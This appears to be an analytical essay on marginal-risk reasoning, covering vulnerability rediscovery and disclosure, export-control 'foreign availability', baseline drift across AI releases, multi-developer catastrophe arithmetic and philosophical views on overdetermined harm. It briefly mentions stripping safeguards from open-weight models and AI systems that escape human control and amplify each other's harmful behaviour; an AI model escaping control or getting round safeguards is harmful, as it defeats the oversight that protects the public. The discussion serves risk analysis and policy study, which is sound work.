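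*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked at 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four pieces of software and counted how many had reports from at least two independent parties. The overall share was 12.7%, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures correct an earlier version, which reported a peak of 19.6% for 2016 and mistakenly counted some duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated or that one person had submitted twice.

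Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used a public database of flaws up to May 2003 to estimate how fast people were depleting the supply of undiscovered flaws. The fastest estimate implies that a flaw takes 48.6 months to find on average, so its chance of being found in a given year is about 22%. Several of Rescorla's assumptions would tend to make that estimated chance too high. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all, in which case the supply of flaws is so large that two people would almost never find the same one.

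Some practitioners believe flaws come to light much faster. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit company Exodus, who put the average life of an exploit closer to one year.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly chance of rediscovery | Expected head start at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median yearly rate | 5.76% | 17 years |
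| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 8.8 years |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 7.4 years |
| Ablon and Bogart, average life | 13.5% | 6.9 years |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 4.0 years |
| Rescorla, fastest estimate | 22% | 4.1 years |
| Brown, quoted by Motherboard | 63% | 1 year |

### Why the estimates disagree

The studies looked at different flaws. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws from specialists who wanted them for attacks, mostly in closed-source software. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to the makers of open-source software, often for a reward. Many people were searching the same code and had a reason to report what they found, so duplicates were more likely. Ablon and Bogart also found that exploits bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so the origin of a flaw may matter a great deal.

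The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as rediscovered when it became public, while Herr and colleagues counted a second report to the software's maker. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND study measures how often flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy mostly worry about rivals who find flaws in secret. The true head start over secret attackers could be shorter or longer than the table suggests.

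A constant rate also fits the data poorly. For both Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This may be partly because people stop reporting a flaw once a patch (a correction to the software) is public, so later rediscoveries are missing from the data. But rediscoveries would also cluster early if some flaws were much easier to find than others.

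Suppose 10% of flaws are easy and take a month to rediscover on average, while the other 90% take 20 years. About 14% of all flaws would be rediscovered within a year, so the formula would give an average head start of 6.4 years, when the true average is 18. Neither number would be much use to someone who has just found a flaw, because that person needs to know whether it is one of the easy ones.

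These studies are only a rough guide to other kinds of knowledge. Ways around an AI model's safeguards may be easier to rediscover than software flaws, because anyone can try prompts. A difficult laboratory method may be harder to rediscover.

### How patching shortens the harm

A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed a patch. If that takes three months, attackers can use the published flaw for at most three months, even if nobody else would have found it for 17 years. The patch also protects people from attackers who would have found the flaw later and kept it secret. Publication can therefore reduce total harm even when attackers are expected to learn of the flaw years earlier than they otherwise would.

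Rescorla gives a condition for this. Let C_pub be the cost of attacks after a flaw becomes public, C_priv the cost of earlier attacks by people who found it in secret, and p_r the chance that such people find it if the original finder says nothing. Disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if:

p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If C_pub is 100 and C_priv is 25, disclosure reduces the cost only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%. A yearly chance of 22% gives about 92% over ten years, which is enough, but a yearly chance of 5.7% gives only about 44%. If faster patching halves C_pub to 50, the required chance falls to 67%.

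This inequality treats harm in ten years as equal to harm today. Most people would rather delay harm, so Rescorla also discounts future harm by 3% to 12% a year. For disclosure to be worthwhile under the fastest estimate of rediscovery, a flaw that attackers discover in secret would then have to do 12% to 52% more harm than one that its finder discloses. Rescorla doubted that the difference was usually so large, and concluded there was little evidence that finding and disclosing flaws was worth the effort.

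Later evidence is more favourable. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery in Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox to measure how hard flaws were to find, and concluded that discovery and patching make it harder for attackers to find flaws. Rescorla had looked for this effect but could not confirm it.

How fast users install patches matters as much as how fast companies write them. Rescorla noted that many machines were still vulnerable months after a patch came out, and Herr and colleagues described similar delays in 2017. The specialists in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so attackers that fast have plenty of time to use one before the slowest users install the patch.

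When a researcher finds a new way around the safeguards of a model that runs on its developer's servers, they can give the developer time to block it before publishing. Some safety work involves knowledge that can't be patched this way. A developer can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and there is no quick patch for a published method of making a virus more dangerous. In these cases, attackers may benefit from the publication until the time when the knowledge would have become available anyway.

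### What AI changes

The rediscovery figures above all date from 2017 or earlier, before AI models could search large amounts of code for flaws. The rate in 2026 is probably much higher for flaws that widely available models can find. As an illustration, if AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, a head start of 17 years would shrink to 1.7 years, and one of 4.5 years to about five months.

AI could also make different people more likely to find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that exploit developers and public flaw-hunters found few of the same flaws partly because they looked for different ones and used different methods. Those differences will matter less if both groups use the same few models. Herr and colleagues similarly observe that when a flaw-finding tool is widely available, malicious people are more likely to be using it.

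But defenders can use these models too. If they find and patch the easy flaws first, the remaining flaws will be ones that current models miss, and rediscovery could still be slow. The rediscovery rate might then jump whenever a better model comes out and fall as defenders catch up, so a single yearly figure would be misleading.

Researchers can sometimes test this claim directly. Before releasing details of a flaw, a researcher could ask several available models to search the same software without hints. If the models find the flaw within a day, attackers could probably do the same, and a long period of secrecy would protect few people. If the models fail, attackers might take much longer to find it, although a better model or a more skilled user might still succeed. The researcher should report failures as well as successes, because one success in a thousand attempts is weak evidence that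 others would find the flaw soon.

### A legal version of the argument

US export law has a version of this argument, called "foreign availability". Exporters may complain that stopping an American company from selling a product abroad is pointless when foreign companies sell the same thing. In 1977, Congress accepted this argument for products freely available to the Soviet bloc, unless the president decided that national security required the controls.

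The current rules are in Part 768 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that runs export controls, applies them to items controlled for national security reasons. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* requires evidence on four points:

- The item is actually available to the country in question.
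- It comes from a source outside the United States.
- There is enough of it to make the US control ineffective.
- Its quality is comparable, including its function, performance and service life.

The third point is demanding for countries on the government's list of controlled destinations, such as China and Russia, because "enough" means enough to meet the country's military needs. A prototype or a few smuggled units usually would not meet those needs. Useful evidence includes sales receipts, shipping documents, eyewitness reports and a sample of the foreign item, but one piece of evidence usually doesn't establish a point.

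Exporters, other interested parties and some expert advisory committees can submit a claim, and the secretary of commerce can also start an assessment. BIS then collects its own evidence, including from the Departments of Defense and State and the intelligence agencies, and the secretary decides. The company that would profit from a positive finding supplies evidence but does not judge the case, whereas an AI developer that compares its own model with a competitor's often does both.

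If the claim succeeds, the government removes the control or approves the licence, unless it has a separate foreign policy reason to refuse the licence or the president overrides the finding. An override lasts six months and can be extended by up to a year. During that time, the government must negotiate with the countries that supply the item to try to end its availability. A government can therefore sometimes remove the alternative instead of accepting it. BIS can also reopen a case if the item later becomes unavailable.

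Two other rules address weaknesses in the argument. A claimant should explain how far the foreign item relies on US technology, which helps show whether the alternative depends on America's own exports. An exporter also cannot use a series of small licences to supply a country with enough of an item to defeat the control.

The test would need changes before it could apply to AI safety work. It doesn't cover whether buyers know about the foreign item or can easily switch to it. That omission may be reasonable when the buyer is a government with a procurement office and spies, but less so when it is a lone attacker. The quantity available also matters little when anyone can copy a file. Even the current rules exempt encryption products from the test if they moved from the military control list to the commercial one in 1996.

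It is unclear how often claims succeed. BIS's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* mentions an assessment involving China in 2014 and 2015, but gives no success rate. The regulation still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as controlled countries, more than twenty years after they joined NATO, which may be a sign that few people use it.

Older evidence suggests that claims were hard to prove. *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the Department of Commerce took an average of 16 months to complete a case, compared with the 90 days envisaged in the 1979 law. Some unfinished cases had been open for up to 47 months. The department had trouble getting evidence and was reluctant to publish a decision unless the Department of Defense agreed. An AI developer or evaluator may have only weeks to decide whether an alternative is real, and after 16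 months the models being compared would probably be out of date.

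## How can marginal reasoning be misused, and how do small increases add up?

A marginal test depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and the people making it often want to go ahead. They can make a dangerous step look harmless in several ways. Even if everyone estimates honestly, increases that are each small enough to accept can add up to a large rise in risk.

### Ways to make the added risk look small

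One way to misuse marginal reasoning is to choose the baseline after seeing the results. Suppose an evaluator has built a program that finds ways around models' safeguards, and publishing it would add more risk than the evaluator's limit allows. Because the measurements are noisy, the program has a 20% chance of passing against any one baseline. If the errors are independent, an evaluator who tries five baselines and reports the most favourable result has about a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵). Evaluators can prevent this by naming the baseline before the test.

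An organisation can also justify a release by pointing to an alternative it created itself. A laboratory might post a rough version of an attack tool in January, then justify a polished version in June by saying such tools are already available. Koessler and colleagues note that when a baseline includes current AI systems, it is often unclear whether the company's own systems count or only those of its competitors. If its own systems count, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Two companies can get the same result by citing each other's latest releases.

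A limit that applies to each step gives people a reason to take smaller steps. If the limit is 0.05 percentage points, a team with a method that would add 0.2 points could publish it as five papers that add 0.04 points each. Krueger's post on marginal risk makes this objection about AI developers, who can move at the same pace in smaller steps. Splitting is harder to notice when the papers are dangerous only in combination, because a reviewer who looks at each one separately may approve all five. The remedy is to judge the series as a single action, much as US export rules do with a series of small licences.

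Claims about rivals are easy to distort because outsiders can rarely check them. A developer might say that a rival's model already helps with cyberattacks and has weak safeguards, even though the rival monitors accounts and bans suspicious users. Someone who only sent the model a few test prompts would not see the monitoring or the bans. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to judge even their own safeguards, and that bias and competitive pressure could lead them to underrate their rivals' safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which includes commitments that depend on what competitors do, says the company will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

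Finally, people can discount the harms of their work as inevitable while counting its benefits in full. Suppose misuse of a published tool adds 0.4 percentage points to yearly risk, while defenders' use of it removes 0.5 points. The publisher argues that 90% of the harm would have happened anyway because someone else would have released a similar tool, which leaves 0.04 points of harm against 0.5 points of benefit. But the other tool would have helped defenders too. If it would have provided 90% of the benefit, the correct comparison is 0.04 points of harm against 0.05 points of benefit. If it would have provided 95%, the benefit falls to 0.025 points, and publication does more harm than good.

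These mostly describe what could go wrong. Alaga and Chen found that the baselines in developers' policies are unclear, which would let a developer choose a convenient one late, but their finding doesn't show that any has done so.

### How accepted increases add up

Baseline drift is the rise in risk that follows when each accepted step becomes the reference for the next. Suppose a rule allows each new release to raise the risk by up to 10% over the level before it. If the starting risk is R₀, the most that the rule allows after n releases is:

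R₀ × 1.1ⁿ

After ten releases that each follow the rule, the risk can be 2.59 times the starting level, so a yearly risk of 1% would become about 2.6%. After 25 such releases, it can be 10.8 times the starting level.

A limit in percentage points lets risk rise more slowly than a limit set as a percentage of the baseline, because the allowed increase doesn't grow with the baseline. If risk starts at 1% and each release may add 0.1 percentage points, it can reach 2% after ten releases and 3.5% after 25.

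These figures are the most that the rules allow, reached only if every release uses its whole allowance and nothing else lowers the risk. Reductions compound too. Ten safety interventions that each cut the risk by 10% would leave about 35% of it. A rule against any added risk would prevent drift, but only if the estimates were right and nobody else was raising the baseline.

The risk rises faster when there are many developers. Krueger gives the example of ten companies that each increase the risk by 1% in a month, for a total of about 10%. If they continued for a year, the risk would be 3.3 times its starting level, whereas one company acting alone would have raised it by 13%. AIGI's *gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025), a note from an Oxford University research group on AI governance, points out that discussions of risk management often focus on one company at a time, although society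 is accepting the risk from all of them together.

Small steps are also hard to measure. Suppose the share of novices who succeed at a dangerous task rises by 2 percentage points with each release, from 5% to 25% after ten releases. Researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group of a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a single step, such as 13% to 15%, but only about 50 in each group to detect the whole rise. A developer who compares each release with the previous one in a small trial could therefore find "no significant difference" ten times in a row while the success rate increases fivefold.

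Rules that compare new models with the best current ones drift in a similar way. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes the most intensive checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, standard checks for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. A model that would have needed an outside audit one year might need only a simplified evaluation two years later, even though it could help attackers just as much. The lighter check may be reasonable if attackers can already use something better. But the best closed models usually have safeguards that their developers can maintain, while users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so an open-weight model well below the frontier could still be the most useful one that an attacker can use without safeguards.

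### Three developers and a risk that belongs to nobody

When two AI systems would each have killed everyone, the risk added by either one also looks small, because the other would have caused the same harm. Krueger's post argued that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable risk of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

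A reader replied with an example in which this estimate fails badly. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. Each has a 10% chance of having aligned its system well enough by then that it doesn't. The first such system decides the outcome, because a well-aligned one would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. With n developers, the risk of catastrophe is:

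(1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9

This gives 72% for one developer, 86.4% for two and 89.28% for three. The second developer adds 14.4 percentage points and the third adds only 2.88, far less than a third of the total.

If all three are already at work, each can truthfully say that the world would be only 2.88 points safer without it. These three shares add up to 8.64 points, which leaves the other 80.64 points, about 90% of the risk, not attributed to anyone.

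The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint result into shares that add up to the whole. Each participant's share is the average of what they add across every order in which the participants could have joined. Three developers can join in six orders, and each comes first in two, second in two and third in two. Each developer's share is therefore (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3 = 29.76 points.

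| Way of counting | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 72.00 | 14.40 | 2.88 | 89.28 |
| Each as if it arrived last | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 8.64 |
| Each as if it were alone | 72.00 | 72.00 | 72.00 | 216.00 |
| Shapley shares | 29.76 | 29.76 | 29.76 | 89.28 |

If one developer stopped, the risk would fall by 2.88 points, not by its Shapley share of 29.76 points. Shapley shares are more useful for dividing responsibility or a total allowance of risk between companies than for predicting the effect of one developer stopping.

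Krueger accepted that the original estimate was too simple, and noted that it works better when the risks are small. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 2.97%, and the last developer to arrive still adds 0.98 percentage points. If each developer is assigned the risk it would add as the last to arrive, the three shares account for almost all of the total.

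### When the risks are linked

The calculation changes if the developers' risks are correlated, and they may well be, since the companies use similar technology. Suppose that in the three-developer example there is the same 80% chance that all three manage to build a dangerous system, and otherwise none does. The risk is then 72% however many developers there are. The first developer adds 72 percentage points and the others add nothing. Once all three are working, each one's last-in share is zero, so these shares attribute none of the 72% risk to any developer, while their Shapley shares are 24 points each.

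Correlation affects the total risk even when each developer's risk is small. Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 2.97% if their risks are independent, but 1% if they share a method and the outcome depends entirely on whether that method is safe. If the shared method were unsafe, all three would fail together, and no careful rival would be left to limit the damage. A developer could overlook this and conclude from the 1% total that joining the other two adds no risk.

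Developers can also make each other more dangerous. Krueger points out that more developers means more competition, which might encourage risk-taking. If a third developer's arrival made everyone hurry and cut the chance of alignment from 10% to 5%, the total risk would be 94.24%, and the third developer would have added 7.84 percentage points instead of 2.88. Williams and colleagues also suggest that AI systems that escape human control might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code. In that case, later systems could add more risk than earlier ones, and the last-in shares could add up to more than the total.

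### Two ways for standards to fall

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparing a company's risks with its competitors' could gradually weaken safety standards, even if every company measured those risks perfectly. They call one a "race to the bottom". If companies may match their rivals, the least responsible one sets the baseline for all of them. If one company relaxes its safeguards, the others could quickly follow to avoid a disadvantage.

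The harm from weakening safeguards depends on how easily attackers can switch between models. Suppose five companies each have a fifth of the attackers, and their safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests. One company then weakens its safeguards, which now stop only 70%. If no attackers switch to its model, 10% of all dangerous requests succeed. If half of the other companies' attackers switch, 20% succeed, and if all of them switch, 30% succeed. If the other four companies then copy the weaker safeguards, 30% succeed regardless of how many attackers switch. Those four companies can say that copying makes no difference only if all their attackers would have switched anyway.

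In its 2025 policy, OpenAI promised to stay a little safer than its weakest rival. Such a promise limits how far a company can lower its safety standards at once, but the company can still lower them further whenever that rival does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could allow companies to weaken their standards collectively. It also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major actions like pausing development.

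Williams and colleagues call the other process a "boiling frog" dynamic. Several companies each make decisions that add a little risk, each of which seems justified on its own. The total rises so gradually that nobody notices. Unlike a race to the bottom, this doesn't require anyone to behave much worse than the others.

One company's decision can also influence another's. Williams and colleagues note that Meta considered benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold, which may have made it more willing to accept weaker safeguards. A second company that compared its model with Meta's could weaken its safeguards too, even if its model did not offer the same benefits.

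A slow rise is especially hard to see when companies measure from different starting points. If one reports a 5% increase over its previous model and another reports no increase over a competitor's, nobody can add the two figures together. Someone would need to track the total, but Williams and colleagues point out that there may be no regulator or other body doing this.

### Budgets and fixed baselines

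A regulator could stop a marginal test from letting risk rise without limit by adding a cumulative budget, which caps the total increase over a fixed starting level. If the budget were 50% and each release raised the risk by 10%, the first four releases would bring it to 1.46 times the starting level. The fifth would fail because it would bring the risk to 1.61 times that level, above the cap of 1.5.

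The budget would have to cover the whole industry, because five companies with separate budgets of 50% could together add 250% of the starting risk. But a single budget would need a rule for who gets to use it. If companies drew on it in order of release, they would have a reason to rush their releases. Equal or Shapley shares would avoid this, but someone would need the authority to set and enforce them.

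Krueger suggests that a company acting alone could be allowed a certain rate of increase in risk, an idea Krueger had not seen anyone else propose. A yearly limit would remove the advantage of taking smaller steps, but it would not stop risk from rising. At 10% a year, risk would reach 2.6 times its starting level after ten years.

A frozen baseline is simpler, because the tenth release is compared with the same thing as the first. One threshold in Anthropic's 2026 policy still refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends leaving a margin of safety, for example by setting a capability limit for open-weight models halfway to the level of a human expert. It recommends this because safeguards are unreliable and risk estimates are uncertain.

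A frozen baseline may stop guiding individual decisions once other people have pushed the risk past the limit. It therefore helps to report how the risk compares both with what it would be if the work stayed private and with what it was on a fixed date.

Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risks other developers' models already pose. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the company's decision to cover both marginal and absolute risk in its August 2026 report. Publishing the absolute risk makes a slow rise easier to notice, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop that rise.

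### Would holding back make things worse?

Some people who work at AI companies would say that Krueger's criticism misses their argument. One reader of the post said that these people think they improve the odds of a good future, and don't claim that the harm they add is small. Krueger replied that the post was criticizing the use of marginal risk as an accepted standard, and the way this justifies taking unacceptable risks, rather than particular people's reasons for their work.

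The three-developer example can show when the companies' argument would hold. Suppose two developers are already at work, and the third is more careful, with a 50% chance of aligning its system instead of the others' 10%. If each successful developer is equally likely to be first, the third's entry lowers the risk of catastrophe from 86.4% to about 76%. In this example, joining reduces the risk if the newcomer's chance of aligning its system is above about 19%.

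The result then depends on whether the newcomer is more careful. If it believes its chance of alignment is 50% but the true figure is 10%, it adds 2.88 percentage points of risk while thinking it has removed about ten. All three developers could make the same mistake. The calculation also assumes that the newcomer doesn't make the others hurry and couldn't do more good in some other way, such as by pressing for regulation.

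Anthropic makes a version of this argument to explain why it changed its policy in February 2026. The earlier policy committed it to keeping its models' risks at acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The company says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the argument an excuse for dropping a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models.

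The argument is weaker for most safety interventions. A company that pauses its main product may lose customers, staff and influence to its rivals. An evaluator who keeps a dangerous set of test questions private usually loses much less, and can still share them with selected developers or a government. Someone else might publish a worse version without precautions, but the evaluator would need some evidence that this was likely.

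Taking other people's behaviour as given also ignores the possibility of an agreement. In the three-developer example, the risk falls by 2.88 points if one developer stops and by 89.28 if all three do. Krueger likened this to a stag hunt, a game where each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

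Suppose each of three developers values its project enough to accept a rise of up to 10 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe. If nobody else is building, starting would add 72 points, so each developer holds back. If both rivals are building, stopping would remove only 2.88 points, so each carries on. Both situations are stable. A developer who applies a marginal test alone will never leave the more dangerous one, but all three would prefer an agreement to stop if they could verify that the others were keeping it.

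### What has already happened

AI companies have weakened their safety commitments, though it is harder to show how much marginal reasoning caused this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger limits. Some cited conditions that depended on competitors. The reviewers said such changes had undermined safety policies across the industry. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

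This is the strongest evidence that standards are falling as Williams and colleagues feared in 2025, when they could only call the two dynamics plausible. But a company can weaken a pledge without weakening its safeguards. Anthropic still came first in the index, with a C+, and its policy commits it to maintaining or improving its existing protections against models helping with chemical and biological weapons. It is less clear whether any company has weakened the safeguards on a particular model because a rival's were worse.

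Safeguards can also fail when no one has used rivals as a reason to weaken them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters were missing from these contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

There is less evidence of a slow rise in risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. Small increases like this could add up, but the company disclosed this one, and two ratings are too few to show a trend. Mowshowitz also notes that the August rating partly reflected greater uncertainty.

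Mowshowitz is more worried about companies rewriting their rules when a model is about to break them. If a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Mowshowitz expects that Anthropic or a competitor would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to loosen a rule, but wants them to honour thresholds even when a case doesn't seem to count, because people rushing to release a model will tend to find reasons not to count it.

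## Is an actor excused because others would have caused the same harm?

Someone who causes harm may say that a rival would have done the same. If true, this may show that the act did not make the outcome worse. But a marginal test measures only the outcome, and whether the actor is responsible is a separate question.

An invented example shows where philosophers disagree. A researcher has found a way to switch off the safeguards of open-weight models. Publishing it would raise the yearly chance of severe misuse by 1 percentage point, after subtracting the benefits to defenders. A rival has found the same method, and once either publishes it, a second publication adds no further risk.

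### George's job offer

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who doesn't share his objections and will probably pursue the work more zealously.

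Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, so on these facts they would tell George to accept the job. A reluctant chemist does less harm than an eager one, and George's family needs the money. On this view, the eager rival gives George a reason to take the job as well as an excuse.

Williams doubts that this answer is right. Utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and Williams links this idea to integrity. But he does not treat it as an absolute rule. In another case, a captain is about to have 20 captives killed, but will release the other 19 if a visitor, Jim, kills one. Williams leaves open whether Jim should do it, and objects to the utilitarian view that the answer is obvious.

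If Williams is right, the researcher still has a reason not to publish even when the rival is certain to publish. Williams does not explain how to weigh this reason against others, so the argument gives little guidance when publishing would also do some good.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist side, on which only outcomes matter, in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His example is also a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. Glover notes that a hired killer or a gas chamber guard could offer the same excuse, that someone else would have caused the harm anyway, and that few people would take it seriously from them. Yet the excuse is hard for a consequentialist to refute.

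Glover answers that the excuse is usually false once we count side effects. The scientist could do useful research instead, which the other applicants might not choose to do. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues a little, whereas a rival who fails to get the job will only complain about the job market. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works slowly would have to deceive people constantly, and the deception could spread to the rest of their life.

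Some side effects build on themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, a small party that loses votes looks less likely to win, so it loses more votes at the next election. Publishing could work similarly if each release of a dangerous method made the next one seem more normal. The researcher in the example could also ask the rival to hold back, and the request would be more persuasive if the researcher were holding back too.

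Williams is sceptical of arguments from side effects, because these effects are often very uncertain and people may bring them in only to have a respectable answer. George's decision would be too private to set much of a precedent. Glover accepts that side effects sometimes favour the excuse. He would accept it, for instance, from a scientist with little influence, a large family and no prospect of other work.

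Some people would still refuse to cause a harm that others would cause anyway. Glover calls their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that a lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover objects that when people refuse in order to avoid doing wrong themselves, others may suffer for it. We can admire someone who cannot bring themselves to do a terrible thing and still think they made the wrong choice.

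Fairness might give the researcher another reason to hold back. If several laboratories keep a method private and one publishes it, that laboratory gains attention while the others lose out by showing restraint. Glover takes unfairness seriously when one person's failure to help makes the work harder for others, as when someone stops pushing a car uphill. But Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) point out that people who care about fairness may think it matters even when nobody else bears an extra burden.

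### Harms too small to notice

Some acts make a difference too small for anyone to notice. Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit eats one villager's lunch, each has clearly done harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but all the plates are still empty.

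Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's contribution as a fraction of the total harm, not as zero. The same applies to 100 papers that each make an attack slightly easier, even if no trial could detect any one paper's effect.

This reasoning does not help when an act adds nothing. The researcher's method is either public or not, so publishing it when it is already public is more like casting an extra vote for a candidate who already has a majority, which doesn't change the winner.

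### What people do together

In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers a case in which two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. The death is an overdetermined harm, meaning that it would still have occurred if either killer had held back. If we consider only the effects of each separate act, neither killer does wrong, which Parfit finds absurd. He proposes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act, considered separately, harms no one.

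Parfit also limits the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this limit, Fred Astaire would count as one of the murderers, because the victim would have survived if Astaire and the two killers had all acted differently.

If the researcher and the rival both publish at the same time, they are like the two killers. Neither one's publication made a difference, given the other's, but both acted wrongly. The principle fits less well if the rival was ready to publish but never did, because then there is only one harmful act.

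Under Parfit's principle, someone could add to an existing danger without acting wrongly. In another of his cases, a poisoner has given someone a dose that will soon kill them painfully. A second person then kills the victim painlessly, as an unavoidable side effect of saving somebody else's life. Parfit blames only the poisoner. By similar reasoning, a researcher who publishes an attack only because criminals are already using it, and so that defenders can block it, would not share the blame for the criminals' attacks.

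Parfit also rejects the idea that people should choose by their share of a joint result. Suppose four people are about to rescue 100 trapped miners, and you could join them as an unnecessary fifth or save ten other people alone. Your equal share as one of five rescuers would be 20 lives, so by this method you should join, and ten people would die needlessly. The Shapley shares described earlier would also be 20 lives each, so choosing by them would lead to the same mistake.

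Philosophers disagree about whether Parfit can hold both views. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* reports Eggleston's argument that blaming people for their part in a harmful set gives moral weight to mere participation, which seems to conflict with rejecting shares. The article itself argues that an act can be wrong as part of a harmful set even if participation has no value of its own.

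Parfit soon gave up the principle. In the draft *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit writes that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. Parfit argues that each person decides individually and should choose the act with the best expected results, given the evidence about what others will do. Parfit adds that even with two killers, it would be hard to be sure that either shot alone would have been enough to kill.

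The draft also has an example about choosing under uncertainty. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are equally likely to be all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. We should close the third gate, although one of the other two would certainly have saved more. A researcher who doesn't know what a rival will do may have a similar option, such as giving the method privately to developers who can defend against it.

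### The chance of making the difference

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains how a small chance of making a difference can be enough to condemn an act. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect on the number of chickens that farmers raise and kill. But a customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken:

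1/25 × 25 = 1

More generally, suppose n people act, one of the acts triggers a harm B, and the acts together produce a benefit g. Each act then has an expected value of (g − B)/n, which is negative when the harm exceeds the benefit.

The researcher can reason in the same way. If there is a 90% chance that the rival will publish at the same time, publishing has a 10% chance of adding 1 percentage point of risk, or 0.1 points on average. To stay within a limit of 0.05 points, the researcher would have to be at least 95% sure that the rival will do so, which means a vague belief that someone else will probably publish is not enough.

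Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to an act if the actor knows it will change nothing. If reliable informants tell a customer that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day, the customer knows that a 67th purchase won't trigger an order, and a consequentialist would object only if the purchase had other effects. A researcher who was certain that a rival would cause the same harm anyway would be in the same position.

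The philosopher Mark Budolfson has criticised the chicken calculation because real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, and suppliers don't respond to every small change in demand. If the chance of affecting 25 chickens is 1 in 1,000, the expected effect is 0.025 chickens, not one. A researcher therefore can't assume their expected effect equals the average effect of everyone who publishes. If attackers already have ten working methods, an eleventh may add far less than the average.

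Kagan also denies that a large harm can consist entirely of steps that nobody could notice. Suppose a torture machine has 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current slightly. With no switches on, the victim says they feel no pain. If no switch made a noticeable difference, the victim would give the same answer with one switch on, with two, and so on up to 1,000, when they are in agony. At least one switch must therefore make a noticeable difference, and anyone who flips a switch might be flipping that one. Julia Nefsky has replied that this argument does not rule out cases in which no single act makes a difference.

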